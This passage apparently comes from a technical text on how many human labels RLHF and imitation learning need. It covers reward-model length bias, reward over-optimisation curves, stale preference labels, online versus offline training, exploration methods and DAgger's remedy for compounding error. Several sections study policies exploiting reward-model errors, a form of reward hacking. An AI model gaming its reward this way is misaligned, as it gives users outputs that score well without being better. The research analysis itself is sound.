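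Other errors matter a great deal, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. To test whether their reward models were sensitive to small but important details, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with minimal edits. They also found that the reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias on every prompt. The policies did learn to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. A thousand comparisons that taught the reward model to score short summaries correctly might barely change its average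 accuracy and still improve the policy. More labels from annotators who favour length would make the bias worse.

Bai's team also found that reward models became less accurate when both answers had high scores. Good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Training the policy pushes its answers into this range, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs overstates how well it can guide a policy that is already good.

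How a developer uses the reward model also matters. Nakano's team used their comparisons in two ways, both starting from a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. People preferred answers from best-of-64 sampling to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 sampling alone. The team suggested that best-of-64 sampling might have done better because it uses more computing for each answer and can try many more websites before choosing. They also suggested that the reward model's scores may have been less reliable on answers from reinforcement learning, since it was trained mostly on answers from the demonstration-trained model and from best-of-N sampling.

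Doubling the number of WebGPT demonstrations raised the imitation-trained policy's score by about 0.13 on a separately trained reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means its answers would be preferred 53% of the time to those of a policy trained on half as many demonstrations. If that trend continued, the team would have needed five to six times their roughly 6,000 demonstrations to match reinforcement learning. This estimate extends the trend well beyond the data, but it may explain why they put effort into comparisons once the model had learned to use the browser.

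### When more data stops helping the policy

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models to see which parts of training from human feedback keep improving results as developers put more resources into them. Most of the experiments used GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and general chat.

The reward model improved with more questions and with more sampled solutions to each, but for the same total amount of data, adding questions helped more. The team drew on 11,000 mathematics questions, varying how many they used and sampling 5 to 40 solutions to each. They then measured how often the solution the model scored highest, out of 4 or 64 new ones, was correct. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should probably spread it over many prompts, although these labels recorded whether a solution was correct, and human preferences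 may behave differently.

The policy benefited much less. The researchers gathered more than 200,000 prompts for policy training. During training, the policy's score from the reward model rose steadily, but its results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. With four sampled answers per prompt, training raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Sampling sixteen answers per prompt with the larger reward model brought the average only to 53.6.

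On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspected that the larger one had fitted the noise in human preferences. They also found that larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

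*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance fell noticeably when more new data was used in policy training. The researchers had a method for selecting the training prompts, and they raised the proportion of newly collected data from 10% to 20% and then 50%. They concluded that good training prompts are scarce and that adding weaker ones can do harm.

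In both cases, the extra prompts were used for policy training, where the reward model does the scoring and nobody labels anything, so these results don't show that human comparisons stop being useful at some number. Hou's team kept the set of labels used to train the reward model fixed. One explanation they offer for the plateau is that the reward model's errors may have limited further gains, in which case better labels could help. Mathematics tests are also an odd measure of preference training, since developers now often train mathematical skills on answers that a program can check.

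### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

To find out how much a policy can gain from comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, varied the number of comparisons and measured the resulting outputs directly. They also derived a formula for this gain, which depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the KL budget, K, the largest average divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

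If you choose the best of many random draws and quality follows a normal distribution, each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less on average than the one before. The best of 10 draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above, the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.85 above. For large N, the best of N draws lies close to √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

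The theoretical model assumes a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a randomly selected fraction p of the responses is suitable. The developer chooses M pairs of responses without knowing anything about their rewards, and an annotator compares the two responses in each pair. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. A policy trained on the comparisons can achieve a higher average.

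Two things limit how much better. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those earns only μ on average. At best, then, it finds the best of about 2pM draws. The KL budget imposes a similar limit, because choosing the best of N samples has a divergence of about ln N − (N − 1)/N. A budget of K therefore lets the policy choose among a number of candidates that grows in proportion to e^K. The tighter limit decides the outcome:

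gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

For the KL half, the proof uses an inequality that holds for every positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The argument for the other half ends with the same expression, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to this bound. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, so 300,000 comparisons cover 774 responses. If annotators never make mistakes, the results give a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This method covers far fewer than 2M responses, but the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large budgets the gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. When annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula and sometimes choose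 the worse response, the gain grows in the same way if responses are ranked by the share of comparisons they win, with a constant that depends on the noise.

The formula suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. This is only a rough guide. For Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons, the formula gives a budget of 11.1 even if p is 1, but their final policy had a KL divergence of 14 and people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones.

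### Testing the formula from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Buying 300,000 comparisons for an experiment would be expensive, so Aouad's team simulated the annotator with a published 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true rewards. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each. They paired these responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. The training sets ranged from 2 prompts (600 comparisons) to all 1,000 prompts (300,000 comparisons).

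The researchers trained a new reward model with 0.6 billion parameters on each of ten training sets. They tested each model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. The reward model selected the response it rated highest from N responses, with N ranging up to 8,192, and the simulated annotator scored that response. For each training set, the researchers recorded the gain at the N that worked best.

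They then fitted four curves to the ten results, each with an adjustable starting level and slope. A curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, one in ln M explained 99.0%, one in √M explained 80.3%, and one in M explained 57.1%. The pattern was similar for reward models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-N sampling with a reweighting of the responses that imitates KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and when the simulated annotator chose the worse response in about a third of the comparisons.

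The experiment thus gives good evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weak evidence that they follow the square root of the logarithm. As the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55. Plotted against ln M over that range, it is almost a straight line, departing from one by about 4% of the total rise. With noisy labels and the smallest reward model, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). For the two larger models with noise-free labels, √(ln M) had a statistically significant advantage.

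The choice between the curves matters to a developer planning to collect many more comparisons. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, a 100-fold increase, would add 59% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 if the square-root curve is right, and 74% if the plain logarithm is.

A good fit doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the formula. In the theoretical model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, but every test prompt and response in the experiment was new to the reward model, so all of the measured gain came from generalising. The fraction p loosely represents this generalisation, but nobody measured p. The true rewards also weren't normally distributed in the four prompts the team examined.

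The experiment's set-up limits what a developer can conclude from the results. The labels came from a single, consistent simulated annotator, whereas human annotators have different tastes. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiment can't separate the value of another label from that of another prompt, and Hou's results suggest that new prompts may account for much of the gain. All the reward models were small. The team chose N by looking at the true rewards on the test prompts, which a real developer could do only by paying for more human judgements. They also never trained a policy.

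Aouad and colleagues also fixed all the pairs before training began. Additional labels might help more if they were collected on a policy's own outputs as it improves, or on pairs chosen because their labels would be informative. The researchers leave both possibilities, along with tests on human preferences, to future work.

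## Why preference labels go out of date during training

Training changes what the policy writes, so a person's choice between two summaries can become less useful over time, even though it remains true.

Suppose annotators compare 10- to 25-word summaries of the bridge article. The longer ones usually win because they have room for both the ferry and the date. A reward model fitted to these votes gives longer summaries higher scores, which is right within that range. Reinforcement learning then makes long summaries more likely, until the policy writes 60-word summaries that mention the worried shopkeepers twice. No annotator has compared a 60-word summary with a 25-word one, so nothing in the data stops the score from rising with length. The developer has to collect comparisons that include the new, longer summaries and refit the reward model. The policy then shifts to another kind of output,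 and the problem can return.

Researchers call this distribution shift: the reward model scores outputs that differ more and more from the ones it learned from.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated annotator to trace the rise and fall in quality that Stiennon and colleagues had seen. The annotator was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, the one with the higher gold score was marked as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, trained smaller reward models on the rest, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model.

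The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons used to train it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so a policy with four times the KL divergence at the peak is no better than the one the developer started with. In the second, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The team chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

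Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then

expected true gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real, so quality rises less than the score but never falls. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the relation between them changes as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected outputs unlike the training data to be the main cause of this. Tang, Guo and colleagues later observed it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They tested a preference model, which predicts the winner of a pair, on the outputs of a policy in training, and its accuracy declined as the policy drifted from the original data.

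A KL penalty did not solve the problem in the 2022 experiments. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, so they gave the policy almost no useful signal. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. The 2,000 figure is specific to this set-up. Christiano and colleagues taught a backflip with 900 comparisons, and the smooth √(log M) curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted to newer language models begins at 600.

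### The predicted value of fresh labels

The reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough idea of what relabelling is worth. Suppose the developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and fits a new reward model to fresh comparisons before each one. Each step gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the k steps together gain

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Training in k rounds instead of one adds b d ln k to the gain. At the distance where single-step training would peak, its gain is b d, so k rounds multiply it by 1 + ln k. Two rounds would give 1.7 times the gain and five rounds 2.6 times.

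Gao, Schulman and Hilton offered the formula for k rounds as a prediction and did not test it. It assumes that the distances add up and that a and b stay the same in every round. It must fail when the steps become very small, because the original formula has an infinite slope at zero. Since a and b depend on the number of comparisons, keeping them the same requires each new reward model to be as good around the current policy as the first one was around the starting policy. Five rounds might therefore need up to five times as many labels as one, or fewer if the old labels still help.

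### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already labelled repeatedly, collecting their helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 covered answers from the initial model. The next 52,000 mostly covered answers that an early reward model had picked by best-of-16 sampling. The last 22,000 covered answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies.

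The team then tested whether the timing of labels matters apart from their number. They trained one policy on the 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large set with about 15,000 from each stage, keeping all other settings identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, Bai and colleagues thought their annotators had probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more careful as well as more recent.

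Comparisons also became harder in later stages. The final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, agreed with annotators on 74% of test comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would leave annotators comparing near-identical answers, so the team used several versions of the policy at once.

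Training can change the course of a model's conversations as well as its individual replies. The reward model predicted larger improvements than crowdworkers reported. Much of the gap arose because the team had based the prediction on single replies to conversations that other models had held, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the new policies from the first message.

Meta also worked on a weekly schedule for Llama 2, training five successive versions of the chat model with human feedback. Before each round of tuning, annotators compared outputs from the latest version, because Meta had found that a reward model could quickly become less accurate on kinds of output it had not been trained on. Annotators also saw outputs from the previous version, so Meta could use the same labels to check whether the new version was better.

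Meta also found that keeping older training data helped. When it fine-tuned the third version of its model only on the second version's best outputs, as chosen by the reward model, the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best outputs from all earlier versions fixed this.

### Fresh outputs without fresh labels

Anthropic's test changed both the outputs and the human labels. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two by giving an offline and an online method the same set of comparisons. The offline policy trained directly on those comparisons. The online policy kept generating new pairs of outputs, and a preference model fitted to the original comparisons labelled them. The online method therefore used fresh outputs but no further labels from the original judge.

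That judge was an 11-billion-parameter gold model, which relabelled four public datasets, including Stiennon's summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. Both methods trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss function, and both sets of policies eventually over-optimised. At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally beat the offline ones, and they reached higher peaks on all four datasets. The result is more convincing because the team tried many training settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. However, the online method used more compute, and the comparison did not correct for this.

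The team then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of outputs | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on chatbot data from Arena |
| The recorded answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by a finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
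| Offline policies are worse at telling winners from losers | Compare this skill with the quality of their writing | Little relation between the two |
| The loss function is at fault | Imitate the winner of each pair instead | Gap remained on most datasets |
| The policies are too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test changed only when the policy saw each pair, because an offline method given the online pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly. A little shuffling did no harm, so a policy can evidently learn from comparisons that are slightly out of date, but more shuffling made results significantly worse. How much order matters also depends on the loss. When the policy was trained only to imitate the preferred response in each pair, fully shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training.

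The second test shows that better answers do not necessarily make better training data. The finished online policy wrote far better answers than the starting policy, but training the starting policy on comparisons between those better answers improved it very little. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy or something close to it. The models were small by today's standards. The researchers had also fine-tuned the starting policy on all the recorded answers, so its own writing was close to the recorded data. Comparisons that a developer borrows from elsewhere may not be as close to what the developer's model writes.

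### Answers the policy almost never writes

Collecting labels on the policy's own outputs keeps them relevant to what it writes now, but they may not cover the outputs that the best policy would produce. For example, readers might most like summaries written as timelines, such as "March: bridge closes, ferry starts. November: bridge reopens." If the policy writes only one timeline in every 100,000 summaries, then 10,000 comparisons of two summaries each have only an 18% chance of including one. If no timeline is compared, no label can favour timelines, so they stay rare.

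Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved how bad this can get. They studied online DPO, which samples two answers from the current policy, asks for a label and retrains. Even with only two possible outputs, there is a starting policy for which the method has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 of a point below the best achievable objective for

½ exp(1 / 8β)

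comparisons, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. That is about 260 comparisons at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. InstructGPT worked best with values around these two, according to Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. The result describes a worst case, in which the starting policy hardly ever produces the better output.

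XPO, the method Xie and colleagues proposed, deliberately explores answers that the policy would seldom have written. To encourage this, an extra term in the loss lowers the probability of the starting policy's answers. Annotators compare an answer from the current policy with one from the starting policy, and their votes steer the policy away from bad answers. Under certain conditions on the problem, the number of comparisons XPO needs does not depend on how well the starting policy covers good answers. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with significantly fewer labels.

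Li and Yan showed that XPO can still waste labels. In their example, the starting policy nearly always gives one terrible answer, and comparisons against that answer can't separate two much better ones. Another exploration method, VPO, draws both answers from the current policy. It may keep comparing two unfamiliar answers with each other when the open question is whether either beats a familiar one.

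Their remedy is to compare the latest policy with the one before it, much as Chen and colleagues regularly replaced the opponent. Li and Yan proved that the total shortfall over T comparisons then grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small, and that no other factor in the bound is exponential. But one of those factors is the square of the number of possible answers, which is small for three answers and enormous for all the summaries a language model could write. The theorem therefore supports this choice of opponent, but developers can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

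### Buying labels on a schedule

A developer who expects to need 60,000 comparisons can't usefully buy them all before training starts, because the outputs that annotators should judge in the last round don't exist yet. So annotators, working models and training runs all have to be ready at the same time. If the developer produces a new policy every week and labels take two weeks to arrive, each batch of labels compares outputs from a policy two versions old.

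According to Lambert, comparisons that a team can't use in training right away often go out of date and are wasted. He describes teams that aren't ready when the last weekly batches in a contract are due, so they pay for judgements on outputs from models they have little confidence in. Demonstrations are easier to schedule because developers use them to fine-tune the base model directly, so people can write them before any policy exists.

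Old comparisons keep some of their value, so the schedule doesn't have to be perfect. Lambert notes that developers loosely call preference data "on-policy" when it comes from the current family of models. A third of the comparisons in Anthropic's preferred mixture came from the first stage. Anthropic also collected nearly all its labels on outputs from 52-billion-parameter models. These labels still improved policies more than fifty times smaller, although training the smaller policies was less stable.

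One company can even reuse another's comparisons. Meta first trained its Llama 2 reward models on public datasets, and it kept using that data after buying its own labels because it saw no harm from doing so. It trained its safety reward model partly on harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had collected on Anthropic's own models.

Offline DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, so it relies entirely on reusing existing labels. It often works, and the developer doesn't have to coordinate annotators with training. But leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, reports that quality rises and then falls with DPO and similar methods, following the same curve as with reinforcement learning.

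Reusing old preference labels fails when the policy's outputs have moved far from the recorded ones, or when the new task calls for different judgements. Meta tested two public reward models on its own helpfulness comparisons, and they agreed with its annotators only 53% and 54% of the time, against 63% for Meta's model. On safety, one of them agreed only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The models also differed in size and labelling instructions, so the gap can't be attributed to distribution shift alone. Lambert cites research in which comparisons of outputs from closely related models worked better than popular public datasets that pool outputs from many models.

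A developer can check an old reward model by having people judge a few hundred pairs of the current policy's outputs. At Scheurer's 61.5 seconds each, 400 comparisons take about seven hours and measure the reward model's accuracy to within roughly 5 percentage points. Accuracy can be low even if the labels aren't stale, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Having a second annotator judge the same pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from their difficulty.

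## Why imitation errors add up over a long task

Distribution shift also affects policies trained on demonstrations, because their own actions can lead them into situations that nobody recorded.

Suppose a developer records ten hours of careful driving and uses behaviour cloning to train a policy that predicts the steering angle from the camera image. The driver kept to the middle of the lane, so nearly every image shows the road from there. When the policy first drives the car, it steers slightly too far left on a bend, and the car ends up half a metre off the driver's line. The camera now has a view that is rare in the recordings, so the next prediction is less reliable. A second error takes the car to a view that is rarer still. The driver would have corrected the first error, but the recordings contain few corrections because the driver rarely needed to make one.

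Researchers call this compounding error.

### The worst case over T steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is off the road. In the situations that the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Then

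cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal argument for the square. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is

Σ (T − t + 1) ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is at most T²ε

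One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps on which that mistake then adds to the loss. If each mistake added to the loss only on the step where it happened, the expected loss would be Tε.

The table uses ε = 0.001, which means that the policy copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time.

| Steps in the task | Worst-case bound, T²ε | Expected loss if the policy never recovers | Expected loss if each mistake costs one step, Tε |
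|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

At 100 steps the two bounds are 10 and 0.1, so the same error rate could mean losing a tenth of the task or almost none of it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which the quadratic growth really occurs. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It learned from correct sequences, but in use it has to rely on its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

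T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε + 1/2

which is 4.7 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100. The same formula describes a chain in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake puts it right again.

### How DAgger collects the missing situations

More recordings of good driving may not help, since they mostly show the same views. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to have the expert label the situations that the policy gets itself into. They called the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

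1. The expert drives, and the developer records each situation together with the expert's action.
2. The developer trains a policy to copy those actions.
3. The policy drives, and the developer records the situations it reaches.
4. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
5. The developer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set and goes back to step 3.

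In the driving example, the second round would include views from half a metre left of the driver's line, each labelled with a steering angle that brings the car back. After a fixed number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The first few policies can be so bad that they reach situations no later policy will reach, and labels for those situations are largely wasted. DAgger therefore lets the expert share control in step 3. At each time step of round i, it uses the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the policy's action otherwise. The simplest version sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, and Ross and colleagues found this often worked best.

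### When cost grows only with length

The guarantee for a policy trained this way is

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + uTε

Unlike in the earlier bound, ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. This bound also includes a new quantity, u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof starts with the expert controlling the whole task, then gives the policy control of one more step at a time. Each handover has an effect only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with average probability ε, and the disagreement adds at most u. T handovers therefore add at most uTε in total.

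How fast the bound grows with T depends on u. If a good driver can bring the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps of any steering error, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.1 for u = 1 and 0.5 for u = 5. On a cliff road where one wrong turn ends the drive, u can be as large as 100 and the bound is 10 again, because labels on the policy's own mistakes help little when even a good driver couldn't recover from them.

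The fall from 10 to 0.1 also assumes the same error rate in both bounds, but the two rates are measured on different situations. A policy that copies 99.9% of the expert's actions in the middle of the lane may do much worse on the verge, and DAgger has to find one policy that does well in both places. Its theorem guarantees an error rate close to that of the best single policy on all the situations collected. That rate may be high if the available policies are too simple to copy the expert everywhere. The theorem also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and its bound includes an additional constant.

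### Karts, Mario and handwriting

The experiments needed far fewer rounds than this suggests. In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, a human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the policy learned to steer from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. With ordinary behaviour cloning, more laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the expert's laps were so similar. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The policy from an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

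In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, had no example of what to do there, and stayed stuck. With DAgger, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units along stages about 4,250 units long. Letting the planner share control, with its share (β) halving each round, raised the average slightly to 3,030, perhaps because fewer of the early labels came from Mario being stuck at the same obstacle. Because a program supplied the labels, collecting 100,000 of them (5,000 a round for 20 rounds) was not a problem.

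The third test was handwriting recognition, where the policy reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 82% without that clue, 83.6% when the policy trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The smaller gain makes sense because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the input, and the image of the next letter stays the same. DAgger needed no extra labelling here because the dataset already contains the right answer for each letter, whatever the policy guessed before it.

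### What DAgger asks of the expert

The kart labels also took little time to collect, assuming the expert could label at the speed of the game. The policy updated its steering five times a second, so 1,000 labels correspond to a lap of about 200 seconds, and 15 rounds to 50 minutes.

Labelling in a DAgger round is harder for the expert than driving. A demonstrator turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. In a DAgger round the car follows the policy, so the expert has to give steering angles that have no effect on what happens next. Stopping at each image for five seconds instead would take the expert 83 minutes for one lap. The expert must also be available again in every round, which creates the same scheduling problem as weekly batches of comparisons, and surgeons or pilots may be harder to schedule.

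DAgger also requires letting the policy make mistakes during training. A video-game kart that falls off the track reappears on it, but a real car needs an empty test site or a safety driver, and a robot arm may break what it is holding. DAgger is most attractive when a simulator makes mistakes harmless or a program can act as the expert. Otherwise, developers usually record demonstrations once and train on those.

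### How many demonstrations the worst case requires

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, so a developer who is paying for demonstrations can't use it to work out how many it takes to make ε small. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's own example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows what happens to a policy that makes mistakes at rate ε, but a policy trained on that task needn't make any.

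Rajaraman and colleagues therefore measured the expected shortfall after N demonstrations. They considered tasks with a finite number of situations, |S|, in which the right action in one situation reveals nothing about the right action in another, or in the same situation at a different step. A policy then makes mistakes only in situations missing from the data. If a situation comes up at some step with probability p, the chance that it comes up for the policy but appeared in none of the N demonstrations is

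p(1 − p)^N, which is at most about 1/(eN)

Common situations add little to the error because the data almost certainly include them, and very rare ones add little because they hardly ever occur. Summing the contributions of all |S| situations gives an error rate of roughly |S|/N. With that error rate, Ross and Bagnell's bound gives a shortfall of about |S|T²/N.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that, up to constant factors, no method can guarantee less, even if the policy can run for N episodes and ask the expert about every situation it reaches. So in the worst case, DAgger is no better than behaviour cloning. This is consistent with the DAgger theorem because, in the hardest tasks, one wrong action in an unfamiliar situation can spoil the rest of the episode, so u is close to T and uTε is close to T²ε.

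An accurate simulator can reduce the number of demonstrations people need to provide. If the developer knows exactly how each action changes the situation, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is at most about |S|T^(3/2)/N. For 50 situations, 100 steps and a target shortfall of 5, the formulas give 100,000 demonstrations without the simulator and 10,000 with it. These are worst-case figures that leave out constant factors.

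### Removing the penalty for length

Real demonstrators follow related rules from one step to the next. A driver uses much the same habits in the first minute as in the fiftieth, so the policy can learn about one from a demonstration of the other. Foster, Block and Misra used this similarity between steps in a 2024 analysis of behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) summarise the finding as showing that the length of the task may have no harmful effect with log loss.

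A simple case explains how. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the developer is choosing from a finite set Π of candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Let q be the probability that a candidate departs from the expert at least once during a whole episode. Until that first departure the two behave identically, so

extra cost ≤ q × C

where C is the largest possible cost of an episode. A candidate with departure probability q matches all N demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). Allowing for every candidate in the set, the developer can be 95% confident that any candidate matching all the demonstrations has

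q ≤ ln(20 |Π|) / N

The bound on q does not depend on the episode length T. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, q is at most 1.7%, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. If the only cost is 1 for a crash, the expected extra cost is at most 0.017 at any length. If every step can cost 1, then C = T and the bound on the expected extra cost grows in proportion to T, reaching 1.7 at 100 steps.

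Rajaraman's T² factor returns if the expert may follow a different rule at each step. With A possible actions, there are then A^(|S|T) candidate policies, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to |S|T. Multiplying by C = T and dividing by N gives |S|T²/N. One factor of T comes from how much can be lost in an episode, and the other from how much there is to learn. Log loss suits this argument because its sum over a demonstration measures how likely the policy is to reproduce the whole demonstration, rather than counting separate mistakes.

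When demonstrators vary, the minimum number of demonstrations needed rises faster as the shortfall shrinks. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Foster and colleagues proved that reaching a shortfall of g takes on the order of T/g demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way, and 1/g² from one who doesn't. In the second case, halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Written summaries belong to this case, since two good annotators will summarise the bridge article in different words.

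The argument also assumes that some candidate policy can match the expert. A driver who checks the mirrors acts on information that a forward-facing camera doesn't record, so a policy given only the camera image will keep making some mistakes however many demonstrations it is trained on. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses such cases with interactive training, in which the policy runs during training and learns from the situations it reaches. The paper also proposes using other recorded data where expert data are scarce.

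### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can copy an annotator's choice exactly. But a steering angle can take any value, and a policy that predicts 3.02 degrees where the driver chose 3.00 has, strictly speaking, made a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that sees n points on an unknown curve, which is never steeper than 45 degrees, and has to predict the rest. It can get within about 1/n of the right value, but if only an exact match counts, we should expect it to be wrong essentially everywhere. With continuous actions, ε is therefore 1 in Ross and Bagnell's bound and q is 1 in the argument above, so neither is useful.

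Distance is the natural measure of error instead. Simchowitz and colleagues found that small distances may not stay small, even in systems that look very safe. They considered systems in which the effect of any push dies away exponentially, whether the expert is steering or nobody is.

Their proof uses two versions of such a system. The demonstrations look the same in both, because they never include an error in one particular direction, say sideways. Let a be the correction that the policy makes for each unit of sideways error. For one choice of the constants, a policy that copies the expert on the recorded data faces these conditions:

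| | Sideways errors die away if a is between |
|---|---|
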